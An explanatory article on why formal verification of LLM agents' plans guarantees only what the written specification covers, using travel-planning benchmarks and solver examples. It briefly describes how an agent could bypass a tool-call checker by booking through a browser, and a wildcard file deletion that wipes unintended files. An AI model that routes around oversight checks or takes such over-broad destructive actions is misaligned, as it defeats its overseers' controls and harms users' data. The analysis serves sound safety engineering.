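# Limits of formal verification for AI agents when the user's intent is only partly formalized

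## What does a solver's guarantee about an agent's plan say?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system behaves as a precise written description requires. Engineers have long applied it to processors, and later to compilers and operating-system kernels. In the last few years, researchers have begun to apply it to LLM agents. Agents are harder to verify because a language model produces their behaviour, which varies slightly each time, and because the description may come from a user who typed two sentences.

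An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses the actions. It acts through tool calls, which are requests to outside functions, such as booking a hotel or charging a card. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, define an agent's plan as a finite sequence of such actions. They worry that because language models produce plans by statistical pattern matching, a plan can read well and still fetch a customer's data before authenticating the customer. Some actions are also irreversible.

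A separate program can check the plan if someone writes the rules in a form the program can evaluate. Each of these rules is called a constraint. For example, "Total cost is at most 600 dollars" becomes $f + h \le 600$, where $f$ is the price of the flight and $h$ is the price of the hotel. The constraints together form the specification. Many agents also work under a policy, which is a set of rules from an organization or a user that applies to everything the agent does.

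### Satisfiable, unsatisfiable, unknown

The usual program for this job is an SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories"). It takes formulas about numbers, strings and similar data and determines whether they can all be true together. Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, a beginner's tutorial, start from a school puzzle. In 10 years Alice will be twice as old as Bob is now, and in 22 years Bob will be twice as old as Alice is now:

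$$a + 10 = 2b$$
$$b + 22 = 2a$$

The solver returns "sat", short for satisfiable, and a solution: Alice is 18 and Bob is 14. Logicians call such a solution a model, a term unrelated to language models. If the 22 is changed to 20, substituting one line into the other gives $3a = 50$, which no whole number solves, and the solver returns "unsat". This answer is strong because it covers all of the infinitely many pairs of whole numbers, which the solver rules out by symbolic reasoning rather than by trying pairs. It also depends on what kind of numbers $a$ and $b$ are. If ages may be fractions, the same two lines have a solution again (Alice is 16⅔), so even in a puzzle this small, the person who writes the formulas makes a decision that affects the answer.

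The third possible answer is "unknown". Barrett and colleagues explain that this can happen because the solver's method doesn't cover every formula in the relevant class, or because the solver reaches a time or memory limit. Formulas with quantifiers ("for every booking, ...") often cause this result. The general problem with quantifiers is undecidable, so no solver can eliminate "unknown" answers entirely. If a checker allows an action when the answer is "unknown", it does so without having proved anything about that action.

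### Finding a plan and proving a rule

People use solvers on agents' plans in two ways, and the same answer is good news in one and bad news in the other.

A planner can give the solver the user's constraints and the available flights and hotels. A "sat" result means the solver has found a trip that fits, which the planner can read from the returned model. This guarantees only that the trip meets those constraints, which anyone can confirm with a calculator.

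The more ambitious use is to prove that no permitted plan or call can break a rule. The solver has no "prove" button for this, so the engineer asks for the opposite. The principle, as Microsoft's *Propositional Logic* explains it for the company's solver Z3, is that a formula is true in all cases precisely when its negation is unsatisfiable. Suppose a booking tool refuses flights above 350 dollars and hotels above 250. To prove that the total can never exceed 600, the engineer asserts the two limits and then the violation:

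$$f \le 350, \qquad h \le 250, \qquad f + h > 600$$

The solver returns "unsat", which means that no prices within the limits can exceed the budget. If the hotel limit were 300 dollars, the solver would return "sat" with a counterexample, such as a 350-dollar flight and a 300-dollar hotel.

If the assumptions contradict each other, the solver can "prove" any claim. Suppose someone mistakenly adds that flights cost at least 400 dollars, which contradicts the existing assumptions. The solver then returns "unsat" whatever claim is under test, so the engineer could "prove" that the trip costs at most five dollars. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trains language models to write formulas for Z3, therefore counts a claim as proved only if the assumptions alone are satisfiable and the assumptions together with the claim's negation are unsatisfiable.

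Agents' rules are often about order as well as about amounts, and a solver needs a way to represent time. The standard trick is to make one copy of the variables for each step. *MANTRA* (2026), which uses Z3 to build compliance tests for agents, has a warehouse rule that the call `assign_warehouse_picker` must follow a call to `check_inventory`. With $t_i$ for the tool the agent calls at step $i$, over $h$ steps, such a rule has roughly the form

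$$\text{for each } i < h:\quad t_i = \text{assign} \;\rightarrow\; (t_0 = \text{check} \,\lor \dots \lor\, t_{i-1} = \text{check})$$

*MANTRA* treats tools the same way. A precondition must hold at step $i$ for the call to be possible (e.g. the item is in stock), and a postcondition constrains step $i+1$ (e.g. a picker now has the job). The solver then looks for a sequence of calls on which the rules and the tool descriptions conflict. If it finds one, it returns "sat" and gives the sequence step by step.

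*Soteria* (2026) applies the idea to an LLM-written plan before it runs. It follows each branch of the plan and maintains a formula describing the possible states at each point, adding each tool's postcondition as it goes. At every call, it checks the tool's precondition. It also checks that the plan cannot get stuck and that every possible execution satisfies every policy rule. If some execution might break a rule, it rejects the plan.

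*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) makes no assumption about the language model. Its proposed search covers every message the LLM could emit, as if the model were an adversary. An "unsat" result means that no session up to a chosen length violates the required property. This guarantee is better than any amount of testing could give, because it would still hold if a worse model replaced the current one. However, it covers only sessions up to that length and only the property as someone encoded it.

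### The set the solver checks and the set the user wants

Let $S$ be the set of outcomes the specification allows, and $I$ (for intent) the set the user would accept. $I$ depends partly on judgments the user has never put into words. For example, she may reject a hotel on sight without having had a rule against it.

When a solver certifies an outcome $x$, it has established that $x \in S$. The user needs $x \in I$. The argument that would take her from one to the other is short:

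$$x \in S \quad\text{and}\quad S \subseteq I \quad\text{together give}\quad x \in I$$

The solver delivers the first premise. The second, that everything the specification admits is something the user would accept, never enters the solver's input, which contains only the formulas that define $S$. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, study the same two sets for computer programs, and they are blunt about this: no one can check the match automatically, because only the user knows the intended set. Writing $I$ down as a formula and asking the solver to compare the two doesn't escape the problem. The solver would then compare $S$ with a second specification, and the user would have to ask whether that one matches her intent. (People can gather evidence about the match in other ways, but evidence is what they get.)

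Strictly speaking, $S \subseteq I$ is more than the user needs, since only the outcomes her agent actually brings about have to lie in $I$. A sensible agent with a sloppy specification may book good trips for years. But then she is relying on the agent's good sense, which the proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

$S$ can fail to match $I$ by being too wide or too narrow. Dai and colleagues give a small example of each. The task is to write a function that takes a list and returns the last position at which an entry is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the right answer is 1, counting positions from zero. One formula that a language model produced for this task is too wide because it accepts −1 for every list, along with every right answer. A buggy program that stops its search one position early returns −1 for the list above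 and passes the check. Another formula is too narrow because it requires the answer to be a position where the list drops, so it rejects the correct −1 for a list that never drops.

Leaving out a requirement either leaves $S$ unchanged or makes it too wide, because constraints only remove outcomes. A trip can satisfy every constraint on price and dates and still put the traveler in a hotel she would have refused. The check also gets easier to pass as constraints go missing, and with no constraints every plan passes. Mistranslating a requirement can also exclude outcomes the user wants. If "leave after nine" becomes "leave before nine", $S$ admits flights she doesn't want and excludes the ones she does.

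People also discover the two errors differently. If a specification is too narrow, the solver finds no trip or a checker blocks a call that is obviously fine, and somebody complains. A specification that is too wide still produces a certificate, so the user learns of the error only from the outcome, if at all.

Formal conditions often seem to be too wide, even for simple programs. Dai and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which GPT-5, a model from 2025, wrote formal input and output conditions for short Python exercises. Among the conditions that raised no false alarm on the correct program, only 39.5% rejected every deliberately broken variant in the test. The rest were presumably too wide somewhere. Newer models may well do better, but those exercises come with a written statement of what the program should do, and a traveler's request usually contains far less detail.

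### "Sound" and "complete"

Both words appear constantly in this literature, with meanings that partly conflict.

Soundness and completeness describe a solver's reasoning. A sound solver returns "sat" only when the formulas have a solution and "unsat" only when they have none. A complete solver always reaches one of those two answers for the class of formulas it handles, while an incomplete one sometimes returns "unknown". Neither property ensures that the formulas represent the problem correctly. As Ganguly and colleagues put it, "a solver checks only the artifact it receives", and if that artifact lacks a premise, the solver may return a valid result for the wrong problem.

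Applied to a specification, "sound" and "complete" describe how it matches the user's intent, but people use the terms differently. Dai and colleagues call a specification sound when $S \subseteq I$ and complete when $I \subseteq S$. In their terms, the formula that always admits −1 is "complete but unsound". Requirements engineers, who work out what a system's users need, would call the same formula incomplete because it lacks a requirement. Their sense is more useful for agents, since the usual problem is a missing requirement. In this sense, a specification is incomplete when it omits one of the user's requirements and so admits outcomes she would not accept. Where the direction of the error matters, "too wide" and "too narrow" are harder to misread.

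### Verification and validation

Software engineers have called this distinction verification and validation since at least 1984, when Barry Boehm published definitions that are still used in teaching. Verification checks whether the product of one phase of development fulfils the requirements from the previous phase. Validation evaluates the finished software against the software requirements. Teaching slides from UC Irvine summarize verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?"

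A solver does verification. Checking whether $S \subseteq I$ is validation, but only in the sense of Boehm's second short question, which asks whether the right product is being built. His longer definition still compares the software with requirements, so if those exist only as a document, validation can also miss a need that nobody wrote down.

Validation is harder in practice for agents. A software team can validate a product over months, with prototypes and interviews, and then ship it many times. An agent that translates each request into constraints produces a new specification every time, and may act on it seconds later. A solver can automatically verify each plan against those constraints, but nobody has a comparably easy way to check that the constraints match what the user wants.

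### What else the proof assumes

Even if the specification matched the user's intent exactly, the guarantee would still depend on several further conditions. Dantas and colleagues describe the pipeline from specification through verification to enforcement as fragile at every stage. *LEANGUARD* (2026) states its conditions more explicitly than most of the systems above and their relatives. It is a checker that sits between an agent and its tools, with a decision procedure proved correct in the proof assistant Lean. Unlike $S \subseteq I$, most of the following conditions can be tested by an engineer without asking the user what she wants.

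- The facts must be right. *LEANGUARD* assumes that its adapter, the code that reports the state of the outside world, reports it faithfully. If a booking site leaves the city tax out of its price, the solver proves something about a number the traveler will not pay.
- The description of the tools must be right. *Soteria* relies on each tool's stated postcondition. If the description of a cancellation tool promises a full refund and the real tool keeps a fee, a proof about the traveler's balance fails along with it.
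- Enforcement must be complete. Every consequential call has to pass through the checker, as *LEANGUARD* also assumes. An agent that can open a browser and book on the hotel's own site has a way around a checker that guards only the booking tool.
- The harm must be of a kind the checker covers. *LEANGUARD* governs tool calls, so false or damaging text in the agent's reply is out of its scope. Its proofs also do not cover the step that turns a free-form conversation into a record that the user consented.
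- The assumptions must be consistent with each other, for the reason the five-dollar trip illustrates, and any bound on the length of a session must be long enough for the sessions that occur.
- The solver must be free of relevant bugs. This is probably the least of the worries here. Some solvers, cvc5 among them, can output a proof of an "unsat" answer, and Barrett and colleagues note that others can use such a proof to validate the answer independently.

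## What can be wrong with a trip that passes every check?

*Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a travel planner in which a language model writes the constraints and the Z3 solver finds a trip that satisfies them. The planner almost always succeeds on the benchmark used in the paper. However, few people would want to take the paper's sample trip, even though it satisfies all the constraints.

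### From a request to a trip

In the sample request, three people in Atlanta want to spend five days in two cities in Minnesota. They have $7,900 and don't plan to drive. They need lodgings that allow parties and would prefer to have the whole place to themselves. The planner handles a request like this in four steps.

1. The language model rewrites the request as instructions in plain English, under nine headings that run from destination cities to budget. Its prompt includes three requests for which the researchers wrote the instructions by hand. For the Minnesota trip, one instruction puts the first journey on day 0, the last on day 4 and the middle one on any day in between.
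2. The language model translates each instruction into Python code that calls Z3, again with hand-written examples to follow. If $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the days of the three journeys, the instruction about dates becomes $d_0 = 0$, $d_2 = 4$ and $d_0 < d_1 < d_2$. The constraints carry labels in words, such as "no self-driving for first transportation". Other lines of code fetch flights, drives, restaurants and lodgings from a database.
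3. The code runs. It goes through pairs of cities, and for each pair Z3 searches for dates, transport, meals and lodgings that satisfy all the constraints together. The search stops after 30 minutes, although in 179 solved requests Z3 needed only 38 seconds on average.
4. If Z3 returns "sat", the language model turns the solution into a day-by-day itinerary.

If Z3 returns "unsat", a repair loop begins. Z3 can return an unsat core, which is a set of labelled constraints that cannot all hold together. In one example from Hao and colleagues, the core identifies an invalid flight for the first journey. The language model searches the flight data, finds no flight between St. Petersburg and Rockford, and suggests a different destination. The user can accept, refuse or explain what she would prefer. The language model then edits the code and Z3 runs again, until Z3 finds a trip that meets the constraints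 or the loop reaches its round limit.

### How well it works

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with 1,225 travel requests, a database of nearly four million records, and a script that tests each finished plan against a list of constraints. A plan counts toward the final pass rate only if it meets every constraint that applies to it. GPT-4's final pass rate was 0.6% when it had to collect the information and plan the trip by itself.

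With Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, as the translator, Hao and colleagues reached a final pass rate of 93.9% on the 1,000 test requests. People often compare this with the 10.0% that OpenAI's o1-preview scored without a solver on the smaller validation set of 180 requests. The solver-based planner scored 93.3% on that same set, so the comparison is fair enough. If anything, it favors o1-preview, which received all the necessary information in advance.

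These numbers are out of date. Even at the time, having the language model first fill in a form with fixed fields raised GPT-4's score on the test set from 90.2% to 97.0%, which left little to gain. Newer language models also plan much better unaided. The 2026 revision of *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the travel company Trip.com, tested GPT-5.4 on requests that began with only a destination and a duration. About 76% of its itineraries passed both the format rules and the commonsense rules, and a loop with external critics raised that to about 85%. TripScore uses different rules from TravelPlanner, so their scores aren't directly comparable, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. But the 10% is clearly no guide to what a current model can do.

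Hao and colleagues also tested the repair loop on 39 infeasible requests for international trips in Christmas week 2023 and on 12 TravelPlanner requests that they had made infeasible. Within 20 rounds, it made an average of 81.6% of the first set and 91.7% of the second feasible. When the language model made all its suggestions at once without the solver, the success rate was only about 25% in each set.

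A repair counted as successful if it ended in a feasible plan. The users were simulated. One agreed to everything, and each of the others refused to change one thing, such as the budget or the airline. The user with a fixed budget was the hardest to satisfy, with 61.5% of the Christmas requests repaired within 20 rounds. No simulated user looked at the final trip and rejected it because of the hotel.

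The 93.9% score has a similar limitation. Hao and colleagues designed their hand-written examples around TravelPlanner requests and tuned the prompts on its training set, so the planner's specification and the benchmark's script covered nearly the same requirements. The score is good evidence that a language model can encode familiar kinds of requirement, but it is not evidence about requirements missing from both the specification and the script. The planner handled new kinds of constraint, such as "nonstop flights only", but someone first had to add a few lines describing them to the prompt.

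### The thirteen constraints

TravelPlanner tests a plan against eight commonsense constraints, which travelers normally take for granted, and up to five hard constraints from the request.

| Kind | Constraint | What the plan must do |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Within sandbox | Use only information from the database |
| Commonsense | Complete information | Omit nothing essential, such as a night's lodging |
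| Commonsense | Within current city | Keep each day's activities in that day's city or cities |
| Commonsense | Reasonable city route | Change cities in a reasonable way |
| Commonsense | Diverse restaurants | Never repeat a restaurant |
| Commonsense | Diverse attractions | Never repeat an attraction |
| Commonsense | Non-conflicting transportation | Avoid combinations such as flying out and driving one's own car back |
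| Commonsense | Minimum nights stay | Stay at each lodging for at least the nights it requires |
| Hard | Budget | Keep the total within the stated limit |
| Hard | Room rule | Respect needs concerning parties, smoking, children under 10, pets and visitors |
| Hard | Room type | Provide an entire room, a private room, a shared room, or anything except a shared room |
| Hard | Cuisine | Include the requested cuisines |
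| Hard | Transportation | Avoid flights or self-driving on request |

These constraints establish that a hotel is in the database, is in the right city, fits the group's budget and allows the dog. They don't test whether it is clean, quiet, close to anything or safe to walk back to at night, or whether earlier guests liked it. For a route, they establish that the transport exists, fits the budget and doesn't combine modes in an impossible way. They don't test how long the journey takes, how early it starts, whether a connection leaves enough time to change planes, or whether a government advises against going there.

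Some of these gaps would be easy to close. The lodging records include a field called "review rate number", which none of the thirteen constraints uses. A minimum rating would take about one line of code. Other gaps can't be closed by adding a constraint, because the data it would need is missing. The lodging fields that Xie and colleagues list contain no address, and they assigned the lodgings to cities at random. The sample itinerary puts the Atlanta group in an apartment advertised as being in a "great area", but the random assignment makes that description meaningless. The flight fields they list don't include connections either.

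None of this makes TravelPlanner a bad benchmark. It was built to test whether language models could handle many constraints at once, and in early 2024 they could not. Xie and colleagues also acknowledge that people may define common sense differently and that the benchmark's criteria rest on the team's own consensus. But it would be a mistake to conclude that a trip is good because it passes all the constraints.

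The Atlanta group's request ruled out self-driving but contained nothing about long taxi rides. On day one of their itinerary, they take a taxi to Minneapolis for 16 hours and 26 minutes, then visit a sculpture garden and have dinner. On day five, they take a taxi home from St. Cloud for 17 hours and 19 minutes. Taxis use up $3,845 of their $7,900.

Day five can't be carried out as planned. The itinerary includes breakfast and lunch in St. Cloud, but the taxi would have to leave before seven in the morning to reach Atlanta that day. The cause seems to be in the hand-written example code, which stores the length of a drive in the variable for its arrival time. The two are equal only if the taxi leaves at midnight. Z3's result follows correctly from this code, but Z3 doesn't check whether the code describes the world accurately, and none of the thirteen constraints compares the time of lunch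 with the taxi's departure.

Hao and colleagues mention a related risk among their limitations. The planner gets all its information from its database and cannot tell unsafe or incorrect entries from good ones, so it could produce a risky plan. For example, Z3 cannot take into account that a hotel is on a dangerous street unless a field records this and a constraint uses that field.

### The solver can report a conflict but not an omission

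The repair loop works because Z3 can return the constraints that conflict. Let $C$ be the set of constraints in the specification, and $K$ the unsat core. $K$ is always a subset of $C$. If a requirement $r$ never became a constraint, it isn't in $C$, so it can't be in $K$:

$$K \subseteq C \quad\text{and}\quad r \notin C \quad\text{together give}\quad r \notin K$$

Omitting a requirement can also hide a conflict, because a specification with fewer constraints is easier to satisfy. If the user's requirements cannot all be met together, a solver given all of them will return "unsat". If one is missing, it may return a trip instead. That trip violates the missing requirement, and the user gets no warning that her requirements conflict.

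Two other tasks on which Hao and colleagues tested their method show both kinds of mistake. In a warehouse task, a robot starts at station 0, visits some stations and returns to station 0. In 4 of the 25 scenarios, the language model created variables only for the stations in between, but required the first and last of these to be station 0. These constraints conflicted with the rest, so the planner produced no plan, and a user would have known that something was wrong.

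In a block-picking task, the planner has to choose ten different blocks of certain colours with the highest total score. For 2 of the 25 scenarios, the language model left out the constraint that the blocks must be different, and Z3 returned selections that contained the same high-scoring blocks more than once. Repeating those blocks raised the score, and optimization often leads to violations of missing constraints in this way. The faulty plans looked like all the others. The researchers could identify them by comparing them with the correct optimum, but a traveler has no such reference for her trip.

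Most of the TravelPlanner failures were visible. In the run that scored 93.9%, 61 of the 1,000 test requests failed. The planner delivered no plan for 46 of them and a plan that broke one of the benchmark's rules for only 15. That is reassuring about the thirteen constraints, but the benchmark's script caught those 15 only because it tested the finished plans against a complete list of its own rules. The score would be the same whether 15 or 900 plans silently failed a requirement outside that list.

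### Nine trips

This invented example is small enough to check by hand. A traveler has 600 dollars for a flight and two nights in a hotel. She can choose among three hotels and three routes, which makes nine possible trips. The table gives each trip's total price in dollars.

| | H1: 60 a night, rating 2.1 | H2: 110 a night, rating 4.3 | H3: 180 a night, rating 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: 190, with a 35-minute connection | 310 | 410 | 550 |
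| R2: 260, with a 90-minute connection in a city under a do-not-travel advisory | 380 | 480 | 620 |
| R3: 340, nonstop | 460 | 560 | 700 |

She would accept only a hotel with a rating of at least 4. She wants at least an hour to change planes, and she would never knowingly pass through a city that her government tells people to avoid. However, the only thing she types is the budget. With $f$ for the price of the route and $h$ for one night in the hotel, the specification is

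$$f + 2h \le 600$$

Seven of the nine trips satisfy it. If the agent asks for the cheapest one, the solver returns R1 with H1 for 310 dollars and can prove that no cheaper trip exists. The traveler gets the hotel rated 2.1 and has 35 minutes to catch her second flight. Adding her other requirements one at a time changes the result as follows.

| Constraints so far | Trips that remain | Cheapest trip |
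|---|---|---|
| Budget of 600 | 7 | R1 with H1, 310 |
| and a rating of at least 4 | 4 | R1 with H2, 410 |
| and at least 60 minutes for any connection | 2 | R2 with H2, 480 |
| and no stop in a city under an advisory | 1 | R3 with H2, 560 |

The set $I$ of trips she would accept has one member, R3 with H2. The set $S$ that the specification admits shrinks from seven trips to one, and $S \subseteq I$ holds only in the last row. The solver correctly returns "sat" in all four rows, but nothing in its output shows that only the fourth specification is finished.

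The least complete specification also produces the cheapest trip, which costs 250 dollars less than the one she would accept. If she compared two agents by price, and both had valid proofs, she would choose the one that had left out more of her requirements.

Adding a missing requirement doesn't always improve the trip. With two constraints, she risks missing a connection. The third constraint removes that risk but sends her through the city under the advisory, which many people would consider worse. Adding a true requirement removes some unacceptable trips from $S$ or leaves it unchanged, but the solver may then pick a worse trip from those that remain. Someone who tests the agent, notices the tight connection and fixes it could easily believe the problem is solved.

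The connection rule also has to allow for nonstop flights. A careful version is

$$n = 0 \;\lor\; c \ge 60$$

where $n$ is the number of stops and $c$ the length of the connection in minutes. Suppose the language model writes only $c \ge 60$, and the database records a nonstop flight with $c = 0$. The constraint then excludes R3, the one route she would accept. At that stage nobody notices, because R2 with H2 still fits and is still the cheapest. Once the advisory rule arrives, no trip is left, and the solver can return a core containing the connection rule and the advisory rule. An engineer who looks at those two labels has a good chance of finding the mistake. So adding one missing requirement can expose a mistranslation of another.

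Suppose that her budget is 500 dollars and that all four constraints are correct. No trip satisfies them. The core contains all four, since removing any one of them makes some trip possible. The repair loop is useful here because the language model can tell her that 60 more dollars would pay for R3 with H2, or that she could keep her budget and take the nonstop flight with a worse hotel for 460 dollars. She can then decide which she minds less.

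With the same 500-dollar budget but no advisory rule, the solver returns R2 with H2 for 480 dollars. No repair loop starts, and she never learns that her wishes conflict. The process feels smoother to her because the agent seems to have understood her request, found a trip with a well-rated hotel and a comfortable connection, and saved her 20 dollars.

### What newer benchmarks add

Real travelers rarely provide the sort of list that TravelPlanner assumes. Qu and colleagues examined more than 300,000 requests made in one month on a travel-planning web application. Only 22.4% of users ticked detailed constraints. Another 39.3% gave little more than a destination and a number of days, and 38.3% described what they wanted in their own words. A specification built from what users explicitly select will therefore probably be short in most cases.

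TripScore therefore goes beyond pass and fail. A plan must first pass a gate made of format rules and commonsense rules, which cover matters such as opening hours and chronological order. It then earns a score for soft quality and for the user's preferences:

$$R = g + a\,q + b\,p$$

Here $g$ is the result of the gate, $q$ and $p$ are weighted averages of the plan's marks for soft quality and for preferences, and $a$ and $b$ set how much each average counts. The soft criteria include how full the days are, how closely the attractions cluster on the map and how good the attractions are. The preferences include pacing and physical effort. In the short requests, users hadn't stated any preferences, so Qu and colleagues had to invent them by drawing from a fixed list. The soft criteria they name don't include a hotel's guest rating or a travel advisory.

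To set the weights, they asked 203 travel experts to compare 1,468 pairs of itineraries, with three experts judging each pair. Both itineraries in every pair had already passed the gate. If all plans that pass the rules were equally good, the three experts would have agreed only by chance, about a quarter of the time. All three agreed 59% of the time, so plans that pass every rule do differ in quality, and experts can see many of the differences. The experts also disagreed often enough to suggest that part of the difference is taste, which no single list of constraints could capture for everyone.

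The finished score, a formula with 13 weights fitted to expert opinion, picks the itinerary that most experts preferred in about 60% of pairs and the less popular one in the rest. This is slightly better than using a language model as the judge, and Qu and colleagues estimate that it is roughly 82% of what the noise in the experts' judgments allows.

They also ranked the planners using only the criteria that a program can test by fixed rules. For the short requests, this ranking was close to the full one, with a correlation of 0.85 on a scale from −1 to 1. For the requests in users' own words, the correlation was −0.07, which means the two rankings were essentially unrelated. This is partly because the full score for those requests includes a language model's judgment of whether the plan does what the user asked. But these users made requests like "a Harry Potter trail", for which no one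 has a fixed rule.

Testable rules do carry some information about the quality that people care about, at least for requests as simple as the short ones tested here. Qu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, with a reward that used only the fixed rules. On the short requests, experts preferred GPT-5.4's plans to the small model's in 70.1% of comparisons before training and 47.7%, about even, afterwards, even though all the compared plans had passed the gate.

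In the live service, users accepted 32.6% of the trained model's plans that satisfied their stated constraints, compared with 18.9% of the previous model's. The plans users didn't accept weren't necessarily bad trips, since people abandon travel plans for many reasons and many users were probably just browsing. Still, the acceptance rates differed widely even though both sets of plans met the stated constraints.

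Formal solvers had particular trouble with free-form requests. Qu and colleagues tested two planners that combine a language model with a solver. With GPT-5.4 as the language model, only 12.8% of one planner's answers to these requests and 1.8% of the other's passed the format rules, though all the answers that passed also satisfied the commonsense rules. The researchers attribute the low pass rates mainly to the planners turning ambiguous wishes into hard constraints until no trip can satisfy them all.

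A planner could instead skip every wish that it cannot state as an explicit constraint. That would avoid the failures in TripScore, since a vague wish for "somewhere nice" makes a very poor hard constraint. But the specifications would then be too wide instead of too narrow, and the traveler might not find out until she arrived at the hotel.

In *RETAIL*, Deng, Feng and colleagues (2025) test planners on incomplete requests. Their dataset contains 10,182 dialogues about trips in China, with weather, reviews and ratings in the database. To create the incomplete requests, they sort the contents of a full request into 12 fields and delete some of them. The planner must then ask for the missing information. The best existing model passed 1.0% of the time, and their own system, a group of agents that steers the conversation by topic, passed 2.72%. The baselines were models from around 2024, such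 as GPT-4o, and the plans had to include details down to tickets and rooms, so the low scores probably reflect older models and a demanding test more than what is possible now.

Deng and colleagues create incomplete requests by deleting requirements, which also limits the omissions their test can detect. Each deleted requirement had a field and a value, and the simulated traveler can supply that value when the planner asks. A planner that asked about all 12 fields would recover every deleted requirement. The traveler with the 600-dollar budget is harder to help if no field exists for travel advisories and she doesn't know that R2 stops in a city that has one.

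## Why are some of the user's requirements never written as constraints?

The traveler with 600 dollars typed one of her four requirements. A patient user with a good form would sometimes list everything, but requirements go missing for at least six reasons, and patience helps with only some of them.

### Assumptions too obvious to state

Meijer (2025), in *Guardians of the Agents*, gives an example in which an omission costs the user her files. An agent has a tool, `delete_file`, that accepts a pattern, so `*.txt` stands for every text file. The user asks the agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt. With $F$ for the set of files before the agent's script runs and $F'$ for the set afterwards, the natural formal condition on the script is

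$$\text{foo.txt} \notin F' \;\land\; \text{bar.txt} \notin F'$$

To delete the two files, the agent writes a script with a single call, `delete_file("*.txt")`, which is shorter than two separate calls. The tool's postcondition guarantees that every file matching the pattern is deleted. Both files match, so the verifier accepts the script, even if it would also delete another file in the folder, such as thesis.txt.

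Meijer's repair is a frame condition, which is a constraint saying that everything not mentioned must stay unchanged. He attaches it to the tool: files that don't match the pattern remain as they were. This isn't quite enough, because thesis.txt does match `*.txt`, and the condition on the script still allows it to disappear. The script needs a frame condition as well:

$$\text{for every file } x \text{ other than foo.txt and bar.txt:}\quad x \in F' \;\leftrightarrow\; x \in F$$

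Now the verifier rejects the script, because any folder with a third text file is a counterexample. The tool's frame condition is still necessary, because without it the verifier couldn't rule out that `delete_file("foo.txt")` also removes thesis.txt, and would reject even a correct script with two calls.

Meijer traces the anomaly to John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who described the "frame problem" in 1969. They wanted to prove in logic that someone who looks up a number in the phone book and dials it will get into a conversation. The proof failed because nothing in the premises implied that the person still had a telephone after looking up the number. With $n$ actions and $m$ facts that can change, one may have to write roughly $mn$ such conditions.

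*The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* separates this technical problem from a philosophical one with the same name. McCarthy (1985) considered the technical problem essentially solved, and verification languages now handle much of it. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a `modifies` clause lists what a procedure may change. A richer language therefore removes most of this cause, but someone still has to decide what counts as a change. For example, Meijer's formulas cover only whether a file exists, so a script that emptied every other file without deleting it would pass. For a hotel booking, "nothing else changes" would be too strict, because a booking should change the traveler's card balance and the number of free rooms.

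The same kind of omission occurs in a task that every programmer knows. In *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the requirement is to sort a list, and the specification requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. Nobody wrote that the output must contain the same items as the input. The benchmark in the paper includes 182 cases, based on short textbook programs, in which a plain-English description and a Dafny contract disagree, and Dafny's verifier accepts the program in every one. (This isn't a failure rate, since the cases were built to pass.)

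More effort helps, but experts also miss requirements. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet an empty result satisfies it whatever the two lists contain.

An agent could also supply the obvious requirements itself. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested this with 205 simulated scenarios. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space, and expects it to spare active projects and files that have no backup. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the criteria in 48.3% of scenarios. This score is a poor guide to ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed, and stronger models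 have appeared since. They also required reviewers to agree unanimously that users generally share each hidden requirement. If people who have never met the user can agree on a requirement, a careful designer or a good language model can probably write it down for her.

### Exceptions without end

Even a requirement that the user states usually has unstated exceptions. Suppose the traveler types "book the nonstop flight". She wouldn't want that flight if the airline's pilots have announced a strike for that day, or if her passport expires the week before. She could never list every exception, because there is always another to add. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

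McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, uses an old puzzle to illustrate why some requirements are never written down. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that holds two people, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines a solver who proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor excludes. If the puzzle-setter excludes bridges, the solver suggests a helicopter. When he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, and then that a sea monster might swallow it.

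McCarthy proposed a remedy he named circumscription. The first step is to write a general rule that leaves room for exceptions, such as "a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it." The second is to assume that nothing prevents it unless the known facts imply that something does. If someone later adds that the boat has a leak, the conclusion that it can cross no longer follows. Logicians call this kind of reasoning nonmonotonic because new premises can undo a conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic a conclusion still follows when premises are added.

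A richer language thus makes the endless list short enough to write by assuming that the known exceptions are the only ones. McCarthy is clear that the resulting conclusions are conjectures. The assumption is safe in a puzzle, where by convention there is no bridge unless the text mentions one, but a traveler at an airport has no such convention. Better data, such as a live feed of strikes and airport closures, would catch some exceptions and is worth having, but it will never cover them all.

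### Words that need a judgment

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 position paper by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, considers rules such as "do not share sensitive data" and "do not take harmful actions". It argues that what counts as sensitive or harmful depends on context, and that formal policy languages cannot express it.

That is slightly too strong, because the rule itself is easy to express:

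$$\text{for every item } x:\quad \text{sensitive}(x) \;\rightarrow\; \lnot\,\text{shared}(x)$$

The missing part is a way to determine which items are sensitive. The position paper calls this "grounding" and lists it as an open research problem. A home address shows the difficulty, since a traveler will give it to a car-rental company but not to the stranger in the next seat.

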